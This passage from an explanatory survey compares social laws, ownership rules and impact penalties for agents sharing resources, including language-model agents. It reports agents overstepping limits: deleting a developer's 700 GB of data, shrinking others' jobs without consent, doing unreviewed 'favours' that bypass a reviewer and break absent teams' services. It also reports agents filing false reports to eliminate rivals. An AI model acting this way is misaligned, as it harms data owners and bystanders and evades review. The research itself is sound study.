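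Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. Their reward also counts a false belief only if it harms the person, although people may object to being misled even when it doesn't. In the cupboard example, the robot protects the person by hiding the expired food, and its reward doesn't favour telling them that the food has expired instead.

### When others do not wait their turn

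All these methods assume that the robot finishes before anyone else starts. A robot that returns the screwdriver after three hours gets a perfect score, even if the tenant came to the bench for it in the meantime and gave up. The test for robust laws covers this kind of conflict, because it lets the agents' actions interleave.

The planner also checks each goal separately, from the same saved state. Suppose two tenants each need glue for a repair, and the robot leaves enough for only one. Each goal is reachable on its own, so the score is zero, even though one tenant will go without. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for sequences of goals.

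Some side effects exist only because agents act at the same time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the example of warehouse robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot is no trouble, but several together shut out the human workers. In their method, a central monitor observes the joint penalty and divides it among the robots, which then plan again. Each robot's share is proportional to

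$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\max} + R - R_i\big)$$

where R is the current penalty, R_max is the highest possible one, and Rᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only its own part, such as the size of its shelf. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

Suppose the current penalty is 6 and the maximum is 10. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the other could not have reduced it. Their values of b are 7 and 5, so the first robot receives 3.5 points of the penalty and the second receives 2.5, even though the second could not have prevented any of it.

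Rustagi and Saisubramanian tried this on two real wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects spent 40.3% of their time in harmful states, and robots using the new method spent 10.3%. An adapted version of the considerate reward did worse than ignoring side effects, at 46.8%. The researchers say each robot became less careful because it received only part of the joint penalty. This is weak evidence against the original method, which was not designed for agents that act simultaneously. The new method is also demanding, since its monitor must already be able to identify which combinations of actions are harmful.

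### Goals that nobody listed

Klassen and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that a planner that protects listed goals can make things worse for agents whose goals aren't listed. The leaky truck, for example, might take a long detour to spare the beaver and the raccoon, and leak oil across a third animal's territory. They add that someone could use the same method to block other agents on purpose, which would take little more than reversing the sign of the weights.

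The researchers wrote their lists by hand. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest learning other agents' likely goals from data, or building general databases of what people tend to want. The planner's model of the world also has to include the relevant facts. If it has no fact for "the vase is broken", the planner cannot plan to avoid breaking the vase. Models learned from data may include many more facts than a person would write down, but the person setting the goal will then know less about what the model contains and may leave more out of the goal.

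Another approach is to measure how much influence people have, whatever their goals. *Empowerment* is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about the state that follows. If a person has four equally likely moves that lead to four different states, their empowerment over one step is two bits. It falls to zero if somebody places a box so that all four moves lead to the same state.

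Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used this measure to test what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps someone else. They trained assistants on 400 random five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence:

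| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal and pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. Some stood on the bystander's goal after pushing a box for the user. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. An assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise.

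Measuring empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that it may count control over features of the environment that nobody wants to control. A robot could then preserve someone's control over the light switches instead of their access to the one tool they need.

### Whose goals count for more

Any method that adds up several people's interests needs a weight for each person. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a garden on a robot's shortest path to an exit. The garden's owner, Alice, loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the robot gives Alice's interests no weight, it tramples the flowers. If it gives them the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times that weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because keeping the next visitor, Bob, out of the garden now counts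 for 200 points. Bob then has to take the longer path too, without having been consulted.

The weights would be hard to choose even if everyone agreed to treat people equally. Different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so equal weights favour whoever has the larger numbers. If the robot relied on Alice to report her loss, she could exaggerate it to get her fence. The auction of Wu and colleagues solves this problem for social laws, but it uses payments, which a household robot does not make.

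*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) lists several alternatives to fixed weights. The robot could maximise the return of whoever is worst off, give more weight to people with lower returns, or let the members of each group vote on what the group values. The paper includes no new experiments, so it is unclear how differently these rules would work in practice.

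More recent proposals derive the weights from principles. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) both reward a robot for the power of all the people it affects, where power means roughly the ability to reach a wide range of goals. Both require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises the total. One simple formula that does this adds up the square roots of each person's power. If two people have 1 and 9 units of power, the total is 1 + 3 = 4. If they have 4 and 6, it rises to about 4.45. The designer no longer has to rank individuals, but still has to decide how strongly the formula should favour people with less power.

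Protecting bystanders can also leave the user worse off. When Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, the bystander gained influence in 52% of the 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced it, with no significant change in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. A person who buys an assistant may not want one that works partly for bystanders, and Yang and colleagues note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

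## One conflict handled by a law and by a penalty

In this invented case, three software agents share a 100 GB disk. The video agent compresses footage, the search agent builds an index and the backup agent prepares an archive. Each job takes a little under two hours and needs 40 GB for working files while it runs. The jobs can't start before midnight and must finish by six in the morning.

An agent earns 10 points for finishing its job. Its working files stay on the disk until it deletes them, and keeping them earns it 1 more point because they speed up its next job. At first, no agent can delete another's files.

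An agent loses w points for each goal side effect, meaning each goal it makes unreachable for another agent. Unlike the original version, this penalty also applies to goals the agent blocks while it is still working.

### Two agents start at the same moment

At midnight, the video agent and the search agent both find an empty disk, and each judges its plan as if it were alone. Each agent's working files will leave 60 GB free, which is enough for either of the other jobs, so it expects no penalty and keeps its files. But together the two agents use 80 GB. The backup agent needs 40 GB, finds only 20 GB free and misses its deadline. Raising w would not help, because each agent expects to block no goals.

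Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed a version of their considerate reward for agents that act simultaneously. At every step, the agent receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\bar r_i$$

where r₁ is its own reward and r̄ᵢ is the reward it expects agent i to receive at that step. The researchers assumed that all the other agents follow fixed policies. In their factory with one key, the first agent returned the key on its way out once the weight α₂ it gave to the second passed 1/90. Once the weight passed 1, it let the second agent use the key first. This cost the first agent another 8 points and gained the second agent 8, so their combined score stayed the same.

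Only one of these agents considered the other. If both had a weight above 1, each might wait for the other to go first. The video and search agents could also both wait, leaving the disk empty.

### One agent starts after another

If the video agent starts at midnight and the search agent at two, the search agent finds 60 GB free and can see that its own files will block the backup job. What it does next depends on w and on whether the backup job can wait:

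| Search agent's plan | Own reward | Total if the backup job can start at four | Total if the backup job must start at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the job and keep the files | 11 | 11 − w | 11 − w |
| Run the job and delete the files | 10 | 10 | 10 − w |
| Give up the job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the backup job can wait until four, the search agent deletes its files whenever w is above 1, and all three jobs finish. If both jobs must start at two, deleting the files afterwards is too late, and the search agent gives up its own job only if w is above 11. Which job fails then depends on the designer's choice of w.

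The video agent could have prevented this by deleting its files at two, which would have lost it 1 point but left room on the disk for both remaining jobs. But 60 GB was enough for either job alone, and the penalty checks each goal separately, so the agent had no reason to delete anything.

### Laws for the disk

A law could divide the night into three slots, with the video agent first, the search agent second and the backup agent last. Each agent may hold working files only during its own slot and must delete them before the slot ends. Every job then starts with 100 GB free, so all three finish. The law is useful, and also robust, because each agent can plan as if it were alone.

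Fernandez and colleagues point out that without a law, an agent that wants a guarantee has to assume the worst about everyone else. Here, the worst case is that the other two agents take 80 GB first, so no agent can be sure of finishing. Under the slot law, each can count on 10 points. In return, each gives up the point for keeping its files, and the backup agent has to wait until four even though the disk has room for two jobs at once.

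An equal size limit for every agent looks simpler, but it can't work on its own, because any limit high enough for one job is too high for three. If no agent may use more than 33 GB, three agents can never fill the disk, but each job needs 40 GB, so none can finish and the law is not useful. A limit of 40 GB lets each job run, but three agents may then try to use 120 GB. The law therefore has to control when agents use the space.

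The agents could also wait until 40 GB is free. This would let two jobs run at once, but it fails if those agents keep their files. Nir and colleagues found the same flaw in a similar problem, where two agents weighing 50 and 60 units shared a bridge that could hold 100. Their first law made each agent wait until the bridge could carry it. Using a planner, they found that the heavier agent could get on and never leave, so the other would wait forever. They then required the heavier agent to reach a bank, and the planner proved the revised law robust.

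A duty to delete files has the same effect on the disk. If agents wait for free space and delete their files when they finish, all three jobs can be done by four.

Each agent still gains a point by breaking the law and keeping its files. The slot law can still work after one such violation, since 60 GB is enough for the next job. If both the video agent and the search agent keep their files, the backup agent cannot start.

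### A rule compared with thinking about others

The agents could do even worse if all three started writing at once. Each would get about 33 GB, and none would have room to continue. This resembles the *dining philosophers* problem, a classic example of deadlock in which people sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each person needs two forks to eat, so nobody can eat if everyone picks up one fork and holds on to it.

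Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to groups of five language-model agents. In the main comparison, all five ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, and chose their actions simultaneously without communicating. The researchers varied the instructions:

| Added instruction | Runs that ended in deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
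| Think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Pick up the forks in an order that depends on your seat | 0% | 0.733 |
| Sometimes wait before picking up a fork | 0% | 0.275 |

The seat rule is a social law. The instruction to think about the others is only loosely comparable to an impact penalty, since nobody changed the agents' rewards, but like a penalty, it leaves each agent to work out how to avoid a conflict. Both instructions prevented nearly all deadlocks. The deadlock rates of 5% and 0% differ by a single run out of 20, so the rule's clearer advantage is that the agents ate more.

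Too much waiting can also keep every agent from reaching its goal. When the agents took turns, groups running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs, mainly because they waited so often that they ran out of time.

### Deleting an absent person's files

Now suppose that Dana, who is away, has left 30 GB of interview recordings on the disk, and that the agents are able to delete any file. The remaining 70 GB is enough for one job at a time.

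The slot law does not mention other people's files. If the video job needs 80 GB one night, the video agent can delete Dana's recordings, run its job and delete its own files by two without breaking any law.

The penalty can even give an agent a reason to delete them. Suppose there is no slot law, the video job needs its usual 40 GB, and the designer has listed only the search and backup jobs as goals to protect. The video agent goes first and has these options:

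| Video agent's plan | Own reward | Free space afterwards | Listed goals it blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its own files | 11 | 30 GB | 2 | 11 − 2w |
| Delete its own files | 10 | 70 GB | 0 | 10 |
| Keep its own files and delete Dana's | 11 | 60 GB | 0 | 11 |

For any w above zero, the agent does best by deleting Dana's recordings. Without the penalty, it would gain nothing by touching them. Klassen and colleagues warned of this danger to agents whose goals are not on the list.

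If the designer also lists Dana's goal of using the recordings, with weight v, the third plan is worth 11 − v. The agent then deletes its own files if v is above 1 and w is above 0.5.

Other penalties have a similar gap. For example, the future-tasks reward of Krakovna and colleagues protects the recordings only if one of the possible tasks requires them.

### Delete only what you created

A designer who has never heard of Dana can still protect the recordings with an *ownership rule* that lets each agent delete only what it created. The same rule protects another agent's results, or a log that an auditor may ask for next year, even if the designer doesn't know who wants them or why.

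Operating systems have long had a rule of this kind. *STICKY(8)* (1993), a page of the BSD System Manager's Manual, describes a setting for directories where everyone can create files, such as the one for temporary files. Only the file's owner, the directory's owner, or the system's administrator can remove or rename a file there. The computer enforces this rule, so the rule does not rely on an agent's willingness to obey. But an agent that runs under someone's account can delete anything that person could.

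The ownership rule also forbids some legitimate work. The video job cannot run when it needs 80 GB, even if Dana no longer wants the recordings. If an agent crashes and leaves 40 GB of files behind, no other agent may delete them. With Dana's recordings also on the disk, only 30 GB is free, so no other job can start until someone with the authority clears space.

Agents are sometimes asked to delete other agents' files. In August 2026, an AI agent deleted 700 GB of data belonging to the developer Sebastien Guillemot, who had wanted it to clean up what other agents had left behind, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*. A strict ownership rule enforced by the computer would have protected Guillemot's own files but also prevented the clean-up.

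A designer can add exceptions, such as for files whose owner has given permission or files past their expiry date. These exceptions only work if owners answer requests or label their files correctly.

The rule also doesn't prevent some harms. The search agent may still delete an index it built last week, even if Dana now relies on it. The rule doesn't stop agents from filling the disk either, so they still need the slots.

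### How the two remedies compare

| | Social law | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know beforehand | what the agents can do and what their jobs need | what others may want or need to be able to do, and how much weight to give it |
| Who must comply | all the agents, or enough of them for the law to work | only the agent with the penalty |
| What it guarantees | under the slot law, every job finishes if all agents obey | if the agent plans optimally and the others wait their turn, the best available balance between its own reward and the listed goals |
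| Simultaneous action | works if the designer has allowed for it | agents can jointly block a goal that neither expected to block |
| Unforeseen harms | the law permits them unless a general rule, such as ownership, covers them | the agent ignores them unless its measure happens to include them |
| Cost to the agent's own task | known in advance, such as waiting or deleting files, but the law may rule out an unusual job | depends on the weight, and ranges from nothing to giving up the job |
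| Typical failure | a gap in the law, a ban on useful work or an agent that disobeys | a missing goal, a badly chosen weight or harm from combined actions |

### Using both

The slot law and the ownership rule each remove one of the penalty's main weaknesses. The penalty works best when agents act one at a time, and the slots ensure that they do. Under the ownership rule, the video agent can no longer avoid a penalty by deleting Dana's recordings, whatever the weights are.

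The penalty can then guide each agent's choice among the plans that the law permits. For example, the law lets the search agent delete last week's index, but if the penalty covers Dana's searches, the agent has a reason to keep it. The designer still has to think of those searches, but the slots and the ownership rule work even if the designer forgets them.

A robust law still works if an added penalty only makes agents choose different legal plans for reaching their goals. But the designer has to recalculate α, the share of its reward that each agent is guaranteed to keep, because the penalty changes what agents are rewarded for.

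If no law keeps the agents apart, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's central monitor could split the penalty between the video and search agents when they jointly block the backup job. Either agent could have prevented this alone, so each would receive half. Unlike a slot law, this equal split does not determine which agent should give way.

Their method also puts each agent's own task strictly ahead of avoiding side effects. If the point for keeping working files counts as part of the task, both agents will keep them and the backup job will still fail. The monitoring also takes computing time. For 100 simulated robots, the basic version needed about 4 minutes when they collected samples underwater and 205 minutes when they worked in a kitchen.

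## Written rules for language-model agents

A designer can give a language-model agent the slot law and the ownership rule for the shared disk as one sentence each. Such an agent is a program built around a model that reads and writes text, and it acts by sending messages, running commands and using other software. The designer writes the rule into a policy file or the agent's *prompt*, the text the model reads before it acts.

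### When a law is a sentence

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, a law forbids actions from a known list. A robot on a grid has only a few possible actions, but an agent with a command line can write and run a new program at any time. If a rule forbids the "delete" command, the agent can still overwrite a file with an empty one, move it where nobody will look, or ask another agent to delete it. The planning test for robust laws doesn't work for such an agent because it needs a description of every action.

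The agent also has to interpret the rule. For example, "Delete only what you created" doesn't specify whether an agent may delete someone else's file after rewriting half of it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language-model agents with older agents that reasoned from explicit, formal rules. Natural language is more flexible but ambiguous. They add that a language model retains what someone tells it in a prompt only for that session. Retraining comes closer to a lasting change, but it is expensive.

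Ågotnes and colleagues could count how many agents broke a law, but the same language model may obey a written rule in one run and break it in the next, so researchers have to measure how often it obeys.

### Rules to read and permissions to enforce

Software can enforce some rules directly. If the operating system protects Dana's recordings, any attempt to delete them fails, no matter how the agent interprets its instructions. A written rule leaves the forbidden action possible and relies on the agent not to take it.

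*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person. In its simulation, 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a travel booking, and one of them made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. With a single agent, the final order respected the request in 88% of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 75% with Claude Sonnet 5. With separate agents, it did so in 44% and 37% of runs, respectively.

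Much of the trouble was that the request arrived too late. In at least 94% of completed team runs across four models, the request went to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent in time in only 47–67%.

The researchers then added rules to every agent's prompt. For food orders, these included waiting to check out until everyone had something in the cart, and not changing another person's items without approval from that person's agent.

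| | Opus 5, no rules | Opus 5, rules | Sonnet 5, no rules | Sonnet 5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request respected | 44% | 58% | 37% | 61% |
| Somebody left out of a completed order | 13% | 7% | 28% | 17% |
| Edits to another person's items that went against the request | 6,097 | 4,582 | 12,475 | 5,191 |
| Share of those edits made before any message from that person's agent | 97% | 93% | 97% | 91% |

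The rules reduced these edits by a quarter for Opus 5 and by more than half for Sonnet 5. But more than 90% of the remaining edits came before the other person's agent had sent any message, so it could not have approved them.

In the enforced version, the software blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. The researchers tested this only on runs that had failed before. Opus 5 respected the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, which include runs that would have succeeded anyway.

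Enforcement has to target the action that causes the problem. When the software let only a lead agent check out, results were about the same as in a plain rerun, presumably because the lead could also order before reading its messages.

Written instructions were enough in another of the simulations, a fully booked clinic where each caller had an agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook it. Many agents offered the urgent patient a waiting list or a later day instead. The researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to use information from relatives who called, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's original scores of 84.3% and 74.2%. The clinic instructions may have worked better than the house rules for food orders because an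 agent could follow most of them alone, while the house rules required it to wait for others.

In the remaining two simulations, the agents had to decide whose work came first. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did.

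In the last simulation, four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release, but there was too little time to test them all. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value. This rose to 97% when the researchers gave them the release manager's order of priority and a lead that dropped the last fix. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. With an order of priority, as with the slot law, the agents don't have to settle who gives way.

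### Restricting the helper instead of the request

An agent can respect every enforced permission and still defeat the purpose of a rule. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate tasks in a shared collection of program files. The software let each agent edit only the files it owned. If Alice needed a change to Bob's file, she was instructed to ask a reviewer, who approved only harmless changes.

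The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. Bob still had permission to edit his own file, so he could make Alice's change without review. The researchers call this a *favour*. Nobody had told Bob to help, and he earned nothing for it.

The experiments used four models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In small invented projects, Bob did at least one favour in 58.8% of the ten-task sequences that had no reviewer. In tasks adapted from real software projects, the figure was 95% for every model. Some of the favours broke services belonging to absent teams.

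The researchers tried two written rules on GPT-6-Luna in the invented projects, with 20 sequences for each condition:

| Added instruction | Tasks with a favour | Alice's tasks completed | Bob's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| Edit only what your own task requires | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Under the first rule, Alice stopped asking Bob. But Bob could read her requests to the reviewer in a shared channel, and he often made the changes without being asked. When the researchers removed the channel instead of adding a rule, favours fell to 20%.

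The second rule stopped favours completely, but Alice then failed every task. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's terms, the rule isn't useful while the reviewer is away, because Alice has no legal way to reach her goal. It can be useful when the reviewer is available, so a designer who adopts it needs a reliably available reviewer or a backup.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried a counterpart of an impact penalty, which penalised favours that harmed an absent team. Where the obvious change would cause such harm, the penalty lowered the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the share of those favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. Harmful favours therefore fell by half, from about 34% of tasks to 17%, while most of the help remained. The rule prevented both the help and the harm, but unlike the penalty, it did not require anyone to detect the harm.

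As a compromise, they suggest letting an agent help outside its task only if a reliable check shows that nobody else will lose by it. They did not test this, and such a check is hard to build without a complete list of everyone the system might affect.

### Giving one agent the duty

A rule that keeps agents to their own tasks can leave nobody responsible for the result. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that across 12 tasks, teams of agents served business goals better than single agents but paid less attention to ethics and safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tried several remedies with five Claude models.

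In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all agents, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. Averaged across the models, the changes to the ordinary team had these effects:

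| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 |
| Team with one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both the specification and the lead | 31.8 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 |

Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix the harm they found. These differences accounted for most of the gap between a team and a single agent. The specification seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work, but it did not make agents test more. This would explain why the specification added to the effect of the lead.

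The safety lead could change any file, no matter who had written it. This is compatible with the rule that stopped favours, despite the apparent conflict, if most agents keep to their own tasks and one has the authority to work on the others' tasks. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap.

The size of the gap was hard to predict. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower than a single agent, the smallest gap among the five models. A test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave elsewhere.

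Giving every agent the same text can cause another problem, because copies of a model tend to respond to it in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests between services. Groups lost more capacity when all nine agents also received the same number than when each received a different one, although both versions used the same numbers overall. The seat rule for the dining philosophers has a similar advantage, since it gives different instructions to agents in different seats.

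### Agents that report each other

Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishers have to find out who broke the law. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report each other. In three simulations, agents advertised products, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half of the agents were "bad", either trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code or told to win at all costs.

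At first, any report removed its target from the simulation. The specially trained bad agents used this to eliminate rivals with false reports, although nobody had taught them to. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they did this out of self-interest too, because overfishing hurts everyone who shares the lake.

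Having a small model check each report helped, but agents could still file false reports at no cost. Removing anyone whose report failed the check also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The most consistent method gave each agent a reputation:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Here v is the number of confirmed reports, f is the number of rejected ones and k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each further false report adds a larger penalty than the last, so an agent cannot keep a good reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. With k = 3, five confirmed and five rejected reports give a reputation of 7/53, or about 0.13. If every report counted equally, it would be 7/13, or about 0.54. Reports from agents with low reputations carry less weight and eventually have no effect.

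The researchers compared how well five methods separated bad agents from good ones in 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. This method came first or second in 11 of them. It still depends on the model that checks the reports, and the experiments did not include bad agents that try to deceive that model directly.

### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents can also settle into shared ways of behaving without a designer. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that similar behaviour doesn't prove that a group has a norm, because its members may be copying each other or each acting in its own interest. So the researchers also asked agents privately what they thought others typically did and what they considered acceptable.

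Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 points and chose how many to give to its group. The game multiplied the group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it gave. An agent maximizing only its own points would give nothing, but if all four agents gave all their points, each would finish the round with 16.

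When agents could discuss their contributions, their views converged. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the standard deviation of what they thought was typical fell from 0.85 to 0.10, and the standard deviation of what they considered acceptable fell from 1.01 to 0.32. They agreed more closely on what others did than on what others ought to do.

These norms arose partly from the questions put to the agents, since just asking them about their expectations raised the average contribution by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model. The four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, were also small and old by 2026 standards.

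An unplanned convention can also undermine a designed rule. Bob's favours, which suited both agents, became a regular way around the reviewer. A designer can examine a written rule before the agents start, but may learn of a convention only after it has caused damage. But a convention can develop in situations the designer never considered. In an open system, designers will probably have to set rules for the conflicts they expect and watch what the agents settle on elsewhere.

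### Human law as the agents' law

People who share a building or a disk with agents won't follow a law written for the agents, and nobody can reprogram people to follow it. But people already have their own laws and customs, which an agent can use to predict what they will do. A rule that robots keep to the right, for example, makes them no safer in a country where everyone else keeps to the left.

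In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that designers should build agents to obey human law. They are concerned that agents able to do computer-based work as well as human experts could also use computers to break the law, as people do, which would endanger life, liberty and the rule of law. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them government power.

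One objection, raised in the discussion of the post *Law-Following AI 1*, is that an agent that follows human preferences will do what an obviously good law requires anyway, so the law adds nothing. But an agent usually follows the preferences of its user, who may want something at another person's expense. The post's series, *Law-Following AI*, argues that a highly capable AI that simply carries out its user's intentions will be lawless by default.

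Another objection is that there are too many laws, and some are not worth obeying. According to the post, though, agents need only follow a defined set of human rules. This makes the task more manageable, but someone has to choose the set.

Society could instead hold the people who use agents liable for the damage, but the series warns against relying on this. In a blog post on liability, Anita Srinivasan (2026) adds that emerging legal frameworks assume a single agent, while real systems often divide a request among agents from different companies. If several agents' actions are harmless individually but cause damage together, it may be unclear which agent's owner should pay. Shi and Naumov's gap-free laws address a formal version of this problem.

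O'Keefe and colleagues would give the agents themselves legal duties without making them legal persons, who also have rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law has precedents for this and whether developers could make it work technically. In the experiments with house rules, agents often broke short, explicit rules in their prompts, which makes the technical question pressing. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as "only a first step".

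Agents that obeyed human law perfectly could still interfere with each other. The law might protect Dana's recordings, but the agents would still need the slot law to determine which of them may use the disk at midnight.

### Learning local customs

Many of the rules that people live by are unwritten. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, give the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel. A care robot would have to learn these rules the same way, from what others do and how they react.

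In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot cover social norms by training agents on a fixed set of values. Norms are too numerous, vary between groups and can change within a single conversation. Many are arbitrary, such as dress codes, but groups still enforce them, often through silence or exclusion instead of explanation. An agent therefore needs to work out the local norms for itself.

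Li and colleagues tested this ability with 50 invented norms, such as a forbidden exit or an unusual way of queuing. A newcomer spent 200 steps among six to ten agents in a simulated café, shop or similar place. Whenever any agent broke the norm, a red X marked that agent for one step. The newcomer then had to complete new tasks there without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score to 90.7%, so the main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. People can therefore help agents a great deal by writing down local rules.

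The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and almost nothing from seeing others follow it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule, but revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience. Learning a rule by breaking it may be acceptable when the rule governs a queue, but not when the first violation could injure a resident.

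Wynn and colleagues found another weakness when they had a newcomer, a small Gemma-3 4B model, answer exam questions with the help of two other agents. These agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as using a particular symbol. The newcomer rarely worked out the norm from memory alone. It did better when another model edited its answers to match the norm, but the edited answers also copied the other agents' irrelevant habits.

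The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that used up many words, such as starting with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the models kept copying. With the strongest editing model, both accuracy and obedience to the norm fell by more than half.

Li and colleagues found less indiscriminate copying. They retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. The red X may have helped, because it showed exactly who had broken the norm and when, whereas Wynn and colleagues' newcomer received only "No response." People often enforce norms with silence, which is closer to "No response" than to a red X, so the *NormGym* scores may overstate how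 well agents would do in a real care home.

Wynn and colleagues warn that an agent that is good at reading norms could use its ability to fit in to deceive or manipulate a group, and they call for transparency and human oversight. They also note that groups can sustain almost any rule by enforcing it. If a team expected unreviewed favours and shunned anyone who refused, an agent that was good at learning norms would pick up that norm too.

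## Side effects of language-model agents on people and their property

A language-model agent that works in people's inboxes, files and databases can damage their data without breaking any rule in its prompt. An impact penalty is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. It requires a record of the world's state, a baseline to compare it with, and a measure of what other people can still do. The record is fairly easy to get on a computer, but the measure has barely been developed.

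### What a comparison of files can show

Software can copy a folder or database before a task and compare it with the result afterwards. It can also log every change the agent makes. The two records don't always agree. Suppose Dana's interview recordings are on the shared disk again:

| During the night | Does a comparison in the morning show it? | Is it in the agent's log? | Effect on Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
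| The agent deletes the recordings | yes | yes | can't use them |
| The agent moves them to another folder | yes | yes | has to look for them |
| The agent deletes them at midnight and restores them at five | no | yes | can't use them overnight |
| The agent makes them readable only to itself | only if it covers permissions | yes | can't use them |
| A colleague edits one of them | yes | no | gets the edited version |

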